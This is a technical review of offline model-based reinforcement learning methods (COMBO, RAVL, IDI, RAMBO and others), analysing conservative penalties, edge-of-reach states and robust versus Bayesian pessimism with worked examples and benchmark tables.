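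As before, the comparison favours MOPO by giving it the true error. An ensemble whose networks all make the same mistake about the gravel would show almost no uncertainty, and MOPO would cross at any $q$. COMBO's penalty is 2β whether or not the networks agree, so a large enough β protects against errors that they share. COMBO is weaker when the model is wrong about pairs the log covers well, because $\rho$ and $d$ can be nearly equal there and the penalty almost vanishes. Real transitions limit the damage because they make up part of the Bellman target for such pairs.

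COMBO's objective needs no error estimate, so the imagined data do not have to come from a learned model. *COSBO* (Kargar and Kyrki, 2024) kept the objective but replaced the model with a physics simulator that had the wrong body mass or length. On Hopper and Walker2d, it outperformed COMBO, MOPO and CQL, even with simulated masses between 0.1 and 3 times the true value. But a simulator contains much knowledge that logged data do not, so these results are weak evidence of how well COMBO handles the errors of a learned model.

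Real robots have continuous states and torques, so hardly any imagined state-action pair exactly matches one in the log. If the network could adjust each pair's value separately, the formula would give nearly all imagined pairs the full penalty. But raising the value of a logged pair also raises the values of similar imagined pairs, so the penalty grows gradually with distance from the data. How fast it grows depends on how the network generalizes across pairs, which no setting controls directly.

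*Exploiting Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Unseen State Augmentations* (Modhe, Gao and colleagues, 2023) brings an uncertainty estimate back into COMBO, but only to help choose the states where rollouts start. The method keeps COMBO's conservative penalty on all rollout data and replaces about half of the logged starting states with perturbed ones. It accepts a perturbed state only if the ensemble's disagreement there falls between the 25th and 75th percentiles of disagreement on logged states. Higher disagreement suggests a bad prediction, and lower disagreement suggests a state too similar to the log to be useful. The method improved performance on several D4RL tasks. Checking whether the estimate falls between two cut-offs is easier than using it to set the size of a penalty.

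### Three propositions and their conditions

Yu and colleagues proved three results for COMBO with a finite table of values. They use the average penalty over the rollouts,

$$\nu(\rho, f) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\rho}\left[\frac{\rho(s,a) - d(s,a)}{d_f(s,a)}\right]$$

which is 0.24 in the three-pair example. It is never negative, and it grows with $f$. At $f = 0.8$ the same example gives 0.85.

Proposition 4.1 states that, for large enough β, the learned value is at most the true value when both are averaged over starting states and the policy's actions in those states. This guarantee is weaker than CQL's, which covers every logged state, and the paper acknowledges that COMBO may overestimate the values of individual logged states. Predicting a policy's return requires the average over starting states, but the policy chooses its actions by comparing Q-values in each state, and the proposition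 does not rule out errors in those values.

For β to be large enough, the penalty has to outweigh both the sampling error in the log and the model's error. Take a pair absent from the log, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1. A total variation error of 0.05 can raise its Bellman target by up to 9.9, so at $f = 0.5$ the penalty of 2β covers the worst case only if β is at least 4.95. At an error of 0.5, β would have to be at least 49.5. Choosing β this way requires an upper bound on the model's error away from the data, as MOPO's theory does. COMBO requires one number where MOPO requires a function of the state and action, but the log does not provide that number either. Yu and colleagues concede that the required β may be quite large.

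The analysis also treats every Bellman target as a blend with a share $f$ of real data, which scales model error by $1-f$, but the objective does not produce such a blend. In the three-pair example, the target for the recovery comes entirely from the model, which is most likely to be wrong on that pair.

Proposition 4.2 gives a sufficient condition for COMBO to be less conservative than CQL:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\rho}\left[\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a \mid s)}\right] \le \mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a \mid s)}\right]$$

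If the condition holds, COMBO's values are at least as high as CQL's, on average over logged states and the policy's actions. The ratio measures how far the learned policy $\pi$ departs from the behaviour policy $\pi_\beta$. Suppose the old controllers chose one action 90% of the time and another 10%, and the new policy picks each half the time. The ratio then averages 2.78 over the new policy's actions. If the average is 2.78 in logged states but 1.5 during rollouts, where the policy stays closer to the old controllers, the condition holds. If the two averages are swapped, the condition fails and the proposition gives no guarantee.

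Yu and colleagues think the condition is likely to hold, because COMBO mainly penalises unfamiliar states from rollouts, not states in the log. But there is some reason to expect the opposite. In a logged state, the penalty favours actions that the old controllers took often, which keeps the ratio small. In a state they never reached, every action is absent from the log and gets the same penalty, so the penalty doesn't favour their behaviour. The implementation further weakens the argument, because Yu and colleagues found training more stable when they added logged states to $\rho$. In practice, COMBO therefore also lowers the estimated values of the policy's actions in logged states, as CQL does.

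The abstract of the paper's first version made a stronger claim, that COMBO's lower bound was tighter than that of prior methods, without the condition on the two policies. The published version instead describes the values as less conservative, and says it is hard to argue that either method attains the tightest possible bound.

Proposition 4.3 concerns improvement over the old controllers. With high probability, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies $J(\hat\pi) \ge J(\pi_\beta) - \zeta$, where

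$$\zeta = f\,E_{\text{sampling}} + (1-f)\,E_{\text{model}} - \frac{\beta C}{1-\gamma}$$

The first error shrinks as the log grows, and the second is proportional to the model's total variation error. The guarantee resembles that of a model-free method when $f$ is near 1 and that of a model-based method when $f$ is near 0. A low $f$ is better when the log is small and the model is good. The learned policy's average penalty $\nu$ must exceed the behaviour policy's by a positive constant $C$. In the first version of the paper, this difference stayed in the formula and was expected to be positive, while the published version makes it an explicit condition.

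A negative $\zeta$ would guarantee an improvement, and Yu and colleagues write that a suitably large β can make the last term outweigh the two errors. But that term is bounded. The learned policy maximises its return in the mixture of log and model, minus its penalty. If its penalty exceeds the behaviour policy's by $\beta C/(1-\gamma)$, its return in the mixture must exceed the behaviour policy's by at least as much. With rewards between −1 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, returns differ by at most 200, so $\beta C$ cannot exceed 2. Once it reaches that limit, raising β further forces the policy back towards the log and makes $C$ smaller.

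With the constants from the proof, the model-error term at $f = 0.5$ is 19,800 times the total variation error. Even with unlimited data, the proposition can therefore guarantee an improvement only if that error is below about 0.01. For a Gaussian model of a deterministic robot the error is 1, as it was for MOPO and MOReL, so the proposition guarantees nothing. It still supports the qualitative point that real data can limit the harm from a bad model and a good model can limit the harm from a small dataset.

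### Choosing β and f

COMBO has no uncertainty estimate to calibrate, but someone still has to set β and $f$. There are two further choices, the policy that generates the rollouts and the states that go into $\rho$. Yu and colleagues wanted to make all of these without testing policies in the simulator. Their rule trains COMBO with each setting on a short list and selects the one with the lowest value of

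$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\rho}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}[Q(s,a)]$$

This is the bracketed term in the objective, and anyone with the logged data and a model can compute it. A low value indicates that the Q-function does not overestimate the value of model-generated state-action pairs relative to those in the data.

On nine D4RL datasets, they compared the rule's choice of β with the real scores:

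| Dataset | Gap, β = 0.5 | Gap, β = 5 | Score, β = 0.5 | Score, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | −778.6 | −236.8 | 54.2 | 40.8 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 28.9 | 283.9 | 55.1 | 9.3 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 189.8 | 6.5 | 89.4 | 90.0 |
| Hopper medium | −740.7 | −2035.9 | 75.0 | 97.2 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 37.7 | 107.2 | 89.5 | 28.3 |
| Hopper medium-expert | −705.6 | −64.1 | 111.1 | 75.3 |
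| Walker2d medium | 51.5 | −1991.2 | 1.9 | 81.9 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | −157.9 | 53.6 | 56.0 | 27.0 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | −788.3 | −3891.4 | 10.3 | 103.3 |

The setting with the lower gap has the higher score every time. This would happen by chance once in 512 attempts, so the rule is evidently better than guessing. Choosing the lower gap was also right in smaller tests of the other settings on the medium data for Hopper and Walker2d.

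In the same table, the wrong β reduces COMBO's score on Walker2d's medium data from 81.9 to 1.9. The choice of rollout actions also matters. On Hopper's medium data, COMBO scored 97.2 with uniformly random actions and 52.6 with the current policy's actions, while on Walker2d's the same choices scored 7.9 and 81.9. The choice of $f$ mattered less. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 changed the score from 97.2 to 93.8 on Hopper and from 70.9 to 81.9 on Walker2d.

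It is unclear why the rule works. If the Bellman targets were fixed, a larger β could only lower the gap, because it gives the gap more weight in the loss. Yet on five of the nine datasets the gap was higher at β = 5. The gap must therefore depend on bootstrapping during training, and none of the propositions links its lowest value to the best policy. A low gap also doesn't mean the values are accurate. The best Hopper policies earn roughly 3.6 per step, a discounted return of about 360 at $\gamma = 0.99$, so a gap of −2,036 is several times larger in magnitude than any real difference in value could be.

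The short list is another weak point, since the rule has only been shown to work for a choice between two values. In the paper's first version, Yu and colleagues chose β from 0.5, 1 and 5 and described which value worked best for each kind of data. That version gives 5 for Hopper's medium-expert data and the later table gives 0.5, yet both report a score of 111.1, so one of the two descriptions is presumably wrong.

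COMBO's attempt still deserves credit by the field's standards. In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) distinguish zero-shot offline learning, which deploys a single policy trained on logged data, from methods that first test several policies and keep the best. They find that many papers tune extensively against the simulator without saying that they are using the second approach, so reported scores are often not comparable. COMBO's rule is zero-shot, whereas MOPO and MOReL relied on true returns. But COMBO isn't entirely zero-shot, because it took its rollout lengths on D4RL from MOPO, which had chosen them by final performance.

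Kargar and Kyrki saw COMBO's results vary with the random seed, the initial weights and the hyperparameters when they trained it on logged and simulated data together. They found no official implementation, so they used a third-party version, which may account for some of the variation.

Yu and colleagues list tuning as an unsolved problem. They have neither an offline scheme that yields one setting for all datasets nor a way to set $f$ automatically from the model's error. Setting $f$ that way would require an estimate of the error.

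### Results on changed tasks

COMBO's best results come from tasks that differ from those the data-collecting policies were trained on. Yu and colleagues used the jumping and turning tasks from *MOPO* and added a third, in which a robot arm has to close a door. The data for this task come from policies that had learned to open the door, with new rewards of 1 when the door is closed and 0 otherwise. The table gives success rates for the door task and average returns for the other two. COMBO's figures are averages over six training runs with 95% confidence intervals, but the paper gives no intervals for the other methods.

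| | halfcheetah-jump | ant-angle | Door closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average logged run | −1022.6 | 866.7 | 5% |
| Best logged run | 1808.6 | 2311.9 | 100% |
| COMBO | 5308.7 ± 575.5 | 2776.9 ± 43.6 | 98.3% ± 3.0% |
| MOPO | 4016.6 | 2530.9 | 65.8% |
| MOReL | 3228.7 | 2660.3 | 42.9% |
| CQL | 741.1 | 2473.4 | 36.7% |

On the jumping task, COMBO's return is 32% above MOPO's and nearly three times that of the best logged run. On ant-angle, where running straight ahead already earns most of the reward, it leads MOReL by only 4%. Door closing tests something slightly different. A few logged runs closed the door, so a method could succeed by finding and repeating them, but CQL mostly failed to do so.

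Yu and colleagues suggest that MOPO and MOReL did worse mainly because uncertainty is hard to estimate so far from the data. That cannot be the whole explanation, at least at the penalty coefficient they used, because MOPO scored only 3,819 on the jumping task even when the penalty was the model's true error.

A second comparison suggests that it matters where the penalty is applied. Yu and colleagues combined CQL with MBPO, training on rollouts but lowering values only for unseen actions in logged states. This version averaged 4,053 on the jumping task, about the same as MOPO. It closed the door 62.7% of the time and earned 809 on ant-angle, less than the average logged run. It has the same model and rollouts as COMBO, and a conservative loss, but that loss doesn't lower values in the model-generated states that a policy for a new task often visits.

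## Short rollouts and states whose values are never trained

Without a penalty, a method such as MBPO can fail even when its dynamics model has no errors. In 2024, Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model with the true dynamics, and training still collapsed on most of the datasets they tried. They traced the collapse to the length of the rollouts. The policy never acts in the final state of a $k$-step rollout, but the Bellman update still uses that state's value as a target.

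### A track with two-step rollouts

Suppose the model of the cart is exact, $s' = s + a$, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The charger is now at position 0, where the track begins, and the only reward is 1 for each step spent waiting there. The log covers only positions 0 and 1, so every rollout starts at one of them and runs for $k = 2$ steps.

| Position | Earliest step at which a rollout can arrive | Do rollouts try actions there? | Do targets use its value? |
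|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 2 | no | yes |
| 4 and beyond | never | no | no |

Some rollouts end at position 2, but this does no harm, because others arrive there after one step and then try an action. Position 3 only ever appears as the final next state. If its entry for waiting happens to start at 50, no update will change it, and the other entries bootstrap from it:

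- $Q(2, +1) = 0.9 \times 50 = 45$
- $Q(1, +1) = 0.9 \times 45 = 40.5$
- $Q(0, +1) = 0.9 \times 40.5 = 36.5$

Waiting at the charger forever is worth 10, so the cart leaves the charger, drives to position 3 and waits there, earning nothing. More rollouts would not help, because each one ends before a third step.

Sims and colleagues call position 3 an edge-of-reach state. Let $\rho_{t,\pi}(s)$ be the probability that a rollout of policy $\pi$, started from a logged state, is in state $s$ at step $t$. Then $s$ is edge-of-reach if

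$$\rho_{k,\pi}(s) > 0 \;\text{ for some } \pi, \qquad \rho_{t,\pi}(s) = 0 \;\text{ for every } \pi \text{ and every } t < k$$

The paper's formal definition checks only steps 1 to $k-1$, but it must also include step 0, because rollouts try actions in their starting states. For models with random transitions, which may give every state a nonzero probability, the definition uses a small threshold instead of zero.

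They also prove that an error of $\epsilon$ in the final state's value contributes $\gamma^{k-t}\epsilon$ to the estimate at step $t$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a five-step rollout passes 95% of the error back to its starting state. A rollout would need about 230 steps to reduce that share to 10%.

This is the missing lunge problem in another form. When SAC trains on a log, every state is familiar, but the policy may choose an unfamiliar action. In a rollout, the current policy chooses every action, so only the last state may be unfamiliar. A dynamics model therefore shifts the problem from actions to states without solving it. With one-step rollouts, every imagined next state outside the log is edge-of-reach.

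### Training with the true dynamics

In their central experiment, Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model with the MuJoCo simulator and kept the rest of the procedure, including the short rollouts from logged states. The penalties of MOPO, MOReL and MOBILE all become zero, because a deterministic simulator has no predicted spread and no ensemble whose predictions could differ. (In a stochastic environment, MOPO's penalty would not be zero, because the true next-state distribution has its own spread.) The method is then MBPO without a penalty. The table compares its normalised scores with those of MOBILE, which used a learned model and a penalty.

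| Dataset | Learned model with penalty | True dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 74.6 | 72.2 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 71.7 | 72.2 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 |
| Hopper medium | 106.6 | 17.2 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 103.9 | 71.5 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d medium | 87.7 | 7.2 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 89.9 | 7.9 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 |
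| **Average** | **96.7** | **38.5** |

MBPO with the true dynamics scores 7.7, while the online SAC agent scores 100 using the same basic algorithm and simulator, so neither the algorithm nor the physics can explain the low score. The main difference is that the online agent ran whole episodes rather than short rollouts.

The size of the drop depends on the comparison. In the first version of their paper, Sims and colleagues compared the same runs with MOPO, which scored only 62.8 on Hopper medium. That version also reports results on the random datasets, where the score fell from 31.7 to 9.5 on Hopper and from 38.5 to 35.2 on HalfCheetah.

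HalfCheetah's resistance is consistent with an earlier result, in which removing MOPO's penalty did not change the average return on HalfCheetah's medium-replay data either. Rollout length may partly explain this. Sims and colleagues used five-step rollouts for HalfCheetah in their own method, but one-step rollouts for most of the Hopper and Walker2d datasets.

The failure does not require a perfect simulator, though the experiment may look artificial because someone who had one would run longer rollouts. On Walker2d's medium-expert data, Sims and colleagues blended the learned model's predictions with the true next states and rewards in varying proportions. MOPO failed as the blend became more accurate, even though they retuned its penalty coefficient over values from 1 to 200.

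### Exploding values with ordinary rewards

The unprotected procedure also fails with a learned model, and there model exploitation could be the cause. On Walker2d's medium-expert data, the Q-values grew beyond $10^{10}$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a policy would need rewards of about $10^8$ per step to justify such values. Sims and colleagues therefore checked the rewards that the policy collected in its rollouts:

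| Dataset | Reward per step in the model | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 4.89 | 5.01 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 2.37 | 2.44 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 3.96 | 3.96 |

The imagined rewards were no higher than the real ones, so false rewards did not cause the explosion. Bootstrapping can cause one, as it did for SAC on a fixed log. Errors in the predicted next states may also have played a smaller role, since they can put the robot in postures whose values were never trained.

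To test the mechanism, Sims and colleagues built a task in which an agent moves around a plane by $s' = s + a$. Episodes last 30 steps, but rollouts last only 10. The rollouts use the exact dynamics and start in a square around the centre. Returns rose for about 25 rounds of training, after which the policy began to steer the agent toward places it had never visited. After about 160 rounds, the agent was reaching edge-of-reach states and the Q-values grew without limit. The final policy moved the agent toward an arbitrary point at the edge, regardless of the reward.

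A second training run used the correct values only at edge-of-reach states. This correction affected 0.4% of the states over the course of training, and the policy learned the task. Because the two runs differ only in those values, the result is strong evidence that incorrect values at edge-of-reach states caused the earlier failure in the plane. The same test would be harder in Hopper because it requires knowing which postures the robot can reach in exactly $k$ steps and the value of each.

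### What the uncertainty penalties were doing

Training with a learned model succeeds when a penalty is added but not when the model's errors are removed, so the penalty must do something besides compensate for those errors. Sims and colleagues infer that it accidentally keeps the policy away from edge-of-reach states. These states tend to lie far from the logged data, where an ensemble is also less certain, so penalizing uncertainty discourages the policy from moving toward them. This would help explain why giving MOPO the model's true error changed its results so little.

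There is little direct evidence for the inference. Sims and colleagues compared MOPO's penalty with the variance of an ensemble of Q-functions, which should be high where values are untrained. The Pearson correlations were 0.49 on Hopper medium-replay, 0.43 on Walker2d medium-expert and 0.27 on HalfCheetah medium. A linear fit would therefore explain only 7% to 24% of the variation, and the variance is only a proxy for whether a state is edge-of-reach. They don't report a sharper test, which would take next states from the simulator but keep the penalty computed by a learned dynamics ensemble. If the penalty works by discouraging edge-of-reach states, it should still prevent the collapse in that test.

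The claim that every uncertainty-penalised method fails with the true dynamics is also too broad. It depends on the assumption that they all reduce to MBPO with short rollouts, which is fair for MOPO and MOBILE but not for MOReL, whose published version uses much longer rollouts.

### RAVL

The remedy that Sims and colleagues propose, reach-aware value learning (RAVL), drops the penalty on dynamics and makes the values themselves pessimistic. It trains $N$ Q-functions on the rollouts and puts the lowest estimate into every target:

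$$Q^n(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \min_{i=1,\dots,N} Q^i(s', a'), \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')$$

At position 2 on the track, the Q-functions agree because they have all been trained there. At position 3 they keep their different initial values, perhaps 50, 12 and −8. The target uses the lowest, −8, so the learned values don't favor leaving the charger.

RAVL's minimum over Q-functions and its added diversity term come from EDAC, but they have a different effect in RAVL. EDAC trains on logged actions, so its Q-functions give conflicting values for any action that the old controllers rarely took. Because RAVL trains on the current policy's actions, its Q-functions conflict mainly on states that rollouts reach only at the end, and the policy can depart further from the log without a penalty. Ten Q-functions were enough for RAVL on all but one dataset.

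With the true dynamics, RAVL scored 101.6 on Hopper medium and 103.5 on Walker2d medium-expert, where the unprotected procedure had scored 17.2 and 7.7. Over the nine datasets it averaged 96.0, compared with 93.8 with a learned model. This small difference suggests that the learned model's errors lowered scores only slightly on these tasks once RAVL controlled the value estimates.

Sims and colleagues had to retune the weight on RAVL's diversity term for the true dynamics, and it rose by a factor of 10 to 200 on the three Walker2d datasets above. The unprotected procedure had no comparable setting to adjust. Tuning is unlikely to explain gaps of 80 or 90 points, but someone with only logged data would not know that a better model needed a larger weight.

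### When model error matters as well

Sims and colleagues acknowledge that learned models of the main benchmark tasks are highly accurate, and that on other tasks model error may occur alongside the edge-of-reach problem. They treat the two as separate and say each may need its own correction. In their experiments with camera images, they kept an uncertainty penalty alongside the pessimistic values because the penalty improved the results.

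Untrained values cannot explain the gap between imagined and real return for MOReL's unprotected Hopper policy. Both returns are sums of rewards over long runs, with no bootstrapped value, so the difference must come from the model. Sims and colleagues have good evidence that short rollouts are the main problem for MBPO-style methods on D4RL's locomotion tasks. But on a task that is harder to model, a method that only repairs the values could still learn a policy that exploits errors in the dynamics model.

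### What the experiment implies for COMBO

Sims and colleagues include COMBO among the methods that fail as models become more accurate, but they did not test it with the true dynamics. Their argument about vanishing penalties also does not apply to COMBO, because its penalty does not depend on the model's accuracy.

In theory, the penalty covers every state the policy visits in the model over an unlimited horizon. In the implementation, however, Yu and colleagues apply it only to the states where the transitions in a training batch begin, which excludes the final state of a rollout. For Walker2d and door closing, they used one-step rollouts, in which every transition begins in a logged state, so the penalty was never applied directly to a state generated by the model.

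On the track, COMBO would thus leave the entry of 50 at position 3 untouched and lower only the values on the way there. With $f = 0.5$, each pair absent from the log loses $2\beta$, which gives

$$Q(1, +1) = 0.9\,(45 - 2\beta) - 2\beta = 40.5 - 3.8\beta$$

Returning to the charger from position 1 is worth 9, so $\beta$ would have to exceed 8.3 to keep the cart from driving off. At $\beta = 5$, the largest value Yu and colleagues tried, the cart still drives off. If the untrained entry were 20, the same $\beta$ would be enough to stop it. COMBO can offset a moderate error, but not one that keeps growing. A neural network may do better than the table, since lowering values at position 2 probably lowers them at position 3 too.

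The published scores favour COMBO. On Walker2d's medium-expert data it scored 103.3 with one-step rollouts and a learned model, so its penalty evidently prevented a collapse there. Making the model exact would probably not remove that protection. Kargar and Kyrki came close to testing this when they generated COMBO's rollouts with a physics simulator that had the wrong body mass, and their method did well on both Hopper and Walker2d.

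### Controlling where rollouts go

Lengthening the rollouts can make untrained final values count for less. *Why long model-based rollouts are no reason for bad Q-value estimates* (2024) finds that errors need not grow exponentially when the policy reacts to the simulated state rather than following a fixed sequence of actions. On a balancing task, long rollouts gave better Q-values than model-free estimates did. Ni and colleagues use the longest rollouts, which run for hundreds of steps and end when uncertainty becomes too high.

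*Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) lengthens rollouts by calling the model less often. The model takes a sequence of $n$ actions and predicts the state $n$ steps later, so a rollout of over 100 steps needs $n$ times fewer predictions and errors have fewer chances to compound. The value at the end of such a long rollout also carries much less weight. To limit model exploitation, the policy samples several action sequences from a network that imitates the logged behavior and takes the one with the highest value. The method uses no uncertainty penalty, partly because the uncertainty of a whole sequence could be hard to estimate.

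Another response is to keep rollouts close to the logged data, where value estimates for untrained states can generalise from nearby trained ones. *Dual Alignment Maximin Optimization for Offline Model-based RL* (2025) looks for a policy that behaves in the model much as the behaviour policy behaved in the real environment. *In-Distribution Imagination for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) instead decides at every step whether a rollout may continue. Kim and Sreenath argue that individually plausible transitions can form an implausible trajectory, so they judge the last eight transitions together.

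Their method, IDI, trains an encoder on the log to give nearby stretches of the same run similar codes. For each new imagined transition, it encodes the latest eight-transition window as $\hat z$ and computes the average distance to the ten nearest codes from the log:

$$d(\hat z) = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{j=1}^{10} \lVert \hat z - z_j \rVert$$

If this distance exceeds the 95th percentile of the same measure within the log, IDI discards the transition and ends the rollout. Rollouts last at most ten steps. Kim and Sreenath tested IDI with 100 of the 1,000 episodes in each medium dataset, because their underlying algorithm already did well on the full data without a model. The table gives normalised scores.

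| Training data and rollouts | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 episodes, no rollouts | 93.2 | 91.5 | 88.7 |
| 100 episodes, no rollouts | 67.4 | 61.2 | 58.7 |
| 100 episodes, 1 step | 74.5 | 67.9 | 65.1 |
| 100 episodes, 5 steps | 84.6 | 79.8 | 75.2 |
| 100 episodes, 10 steps | 78.9 | 72.1 | 69.4 |
| 100 episodes, ended by an uncertainty threshold | 86.4 | 81.7 | 77.8 |
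| 100 episodes, IDI | 88.1 | 85.4 | 81.9 |

IDI recovered about four fifths of the performance lost with the smaller dataset. Its lead over the uncertainty threshold is only 1.7 to 4.1 points, with standard deviations of about 2 to 3 over five training runs. Kim and Sreenath also report that IDI's distance measure correlated at 0.94 with rollout error on HalfCheetah, compared with 0.31 for ensemble disagreement. Part of that correlation probably arises because both distance and error rise with each step.

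IDI does not solve the edge-of-reach problem, which Kim and Sreenath do not mention. When IDI discards a transition, its starting state may remain in the data only as a next state, and the update still bootstraps from that state's value. Yet even one-step rollouts improved the scores in their experiments. This is probably because the underlying algorithm penalises departures from the behaviour policy and computes its targets from actions that imitate those in the log, which leaves the policy less free to move toward overvalued states at the edge.

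Leaving out the final update, a seemingly more direct fix, only moves the untrained entry one step closer to the log. *Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Anti-Exploration* (2024) leaves out this update when it stops a rollout because the policy has strayed too far from the data. On the track, skipping the update for the move from 2 to 3 would leave $Q(2, +1)$ at its own arbitrary starting value, and position 1 would bootstrap from that. Something else would still have to keep the policy from choosing +1 at position 2.

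## Planning for the worst plausible model or for the average one

The cart's log does not show whether there is a wall between positions 4 and 5. Suppose the engineers consider both possibilities equally likely, and that waiting now earns 0.01 per step, for a discounted total of 0.1 at $\gamma = 0.9$.

| Policy at position 5 | Return without wall | Return with wall | Worst | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
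| wait forever | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| push left forever | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| push left once, then wait if the cart has not moved | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.495 |

Let $\mathcal{M}_D$ be the set of models that agree with the log $D$ wherever it has data, and let $J(\pi, m)$ be the return of policy $\pi$ in model $m$. The robust objective plans for the worst member of the set, and the Bayesian objective plans for the average:

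$$\max_\pi \min_{m \in \mathcal{M}_D} J(\pi, m) \qquad\qquad \max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{m \sim P(m \mid D)}\big[J(\pi, m)\big]$$

Here $P(m \mid D)$ is the posterior probability of each model given the log. Waiting is optimal under the robust objective, and pushing once is optimal under the Bayesian one. The single-push policy needs memory because the cart is at position 5 both before and after a failed push.

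### How a reward penalty approximates the worst case

MOPO's penalty is a rough version of the robust objective. Ni and colleagues show the connection by letting an adversary replace the next-state distribution $T$ with another distribution $m$, at a price of $\alpha$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. If $V$ is the value of the next state, the adversary's best choice gives

$$\min_m \Big\{\mathbb{E}_m[V] + \alpha D_{KL}(m \,\Vert\, T)\Big\} = -\alpha \log \mathbb{E}_T\big[e^{-V/\alpha}\big] \approx \mathbb{E}_T[V] - \frac{1}{2\alpha}\mathrm{Var}_T[V]$$

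The right-hand side is an ordinary expected value minus a penalty for uncertainty. Lowering $\alpha$ makes the adversary stronger and the penalty larger, so $1/\alpha$ has the same role as $\lambda$ in MOPO.

The approximation is accurate only when the adversary is weak. With three equally likely next states worth 10, 10 and 0, the exact value at $\alpha = 10$ is 5.5 and the approximation is 5.6. At $\alpha = 1$ the exact value is 1.1, but the approximation is −4.4, lower than the worst of the three outcomes. A heavily penalised policy can therefore be optimised for something worse than any plausible model predicts.

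The derivation also penalises variation in value, whereas MOPO penalises the predicted spread of states. Like MOBILE, *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief* (Guo, Shao and Geng, 2022) objects to substituting the spread of states for variation in value, because models may disagree about the next state without disagreeing about its value.

Model-free methods also fit the framework, but with a much more pessimistic set of models. Ni and colleagues show that restricting the Bellman target to logged actions, as BEAR and IQL do in theory, amounts to assuming that any unlogged action may trap the agent forever at the lowest possible reward.

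### Searching for a bad model

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, train the adversary directly. Their method, robust adversarial model-based offline RL, starts from the maximum-likelihood model $\hat T_0$ and considers every model that stays close to it on the log:

$$\mathcal{M}_D = \Big\{\hat T : \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim D}\big[D_{TV}(\hat T_0(s,a), \hat T(s,a))^2\big] \le \xi\Big\}$$

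Away from the log there is no restriction at all. RAMBO alternates between improving the policy inside the current model and changing the model to hurt the policy. If $\phi$ stands for the model's parameters, the second step follows the gradient

$$\nabla_\phi V = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a)\big)\, \nabla_\phi \log \hat T_\phi(s', r \mid s, a)\Big]$$

downhill. The bracket is positive when an imagined outcome is better than the critic expected, so the update makes that outcome less likely. At the same time, the model must keep predicting the logged transitions accurately. For the cart, moving from 5 to 4 is better than expected and no logged transition supports it, so the adversary can build the wall.

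RAMBO's theory guarantees that, with high probability, a policy's value in the worst model is no higher than its true value. It also guarantees a policy about as good as any whose states and actions the log covers well. Both results require the true dynamics to be in $\mathcal{M}_D$. As with MOPO's guarantee, using a Gaussian model for a deterministic robot undermines this condition, because the set contains the true dynamics only if $\xi$ is at least 1, when it contains every model.

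Rigter and colleagues say that RAMBO requires no uncertainty estimation, and its training has no term for it. But $\xi$ still limits how much the adversary can change the model's predictions on the logged transitions, and the form of the model limits how much it can change them elsewhere. The cart's linear model, for example, cannot represent a wall, and three logged transitions fix its weights, so an adversary that has to fit them exactly can change nothing. With a neural network, the adversary's freedom depends on how much changing a prediction for an unlogged move disturbs the predictions for logged ones, and nobody sets or measures this effect.

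### Choosing among sampled models

Guo and colleagues think the robust objective focuses too much on a single bad model and ignores what is known about how likely each model is. They keep a belief distribution over dynamics. For each Bellman update, their method draws $N$ candidate models from the belief, sorts them by the value of the next state each predicts, and uses the $k$-th lowest.

This procedure is equivalent to ordinary planning with a distorted belief. If $F$ is the fraction of the belief that gives a lower value than a particular model, the method multiplies that model's probability by a factor proportional to

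$$F^{\,k-1}(1-F)^{N-k}$$

which is largest at the quantile $(k-1)/(N-1)$. With $N = k = 1$ there is no distortion. In the cart's two-world problem with $k = 1$, the wall's probability rises from 50% to 75% at $N = 2$ and to 97% at $N = 5$, because a single draw with a wall is enough. Guo and colleagues prove that the estimated return always falls as $N$ grows and rises with $k$, so the two numbers work as a dial for pessimism.

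In *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2026) use the ensemble as the set of plausible models and take the member with the lowest target in each update. Optimising the worst case directly would be slow, so each round solves an easier problem that penalises the policy for moving away from its previous version. They prove that the worst-case return never drops between rounds. In practice they also cap the Q-values at $1/(1-\gamma)$ to prevent overestimation early in training, so pessimism about the dynamics was evidently not enough to control the values by itself.

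The other method is the posterior hybrid Bayesian belief (PhyB), from *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*. To make the belief deliberately pessimistic, Lin and colleagues keep only the $k$ models with the lowest values and average them with weights proportional to $e^{-q/\lambda}$, where $q$ is a model's value and $\lambda$ controls how even the weights are.

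Suppose five equally likely models give next-state values of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10:

| Rule | Value |
|---|---|
| plain average | 6.0 |
| second lowest of five random draws (Guo and colleagues) | 4.3 |
| average minus one standard deviation | 3.2 |
| weighted average of the lowest three, $\lambda = 2$ (PhyB) | 2.8 |
| lowest (robust regularised policy iteration) | 2.0 |

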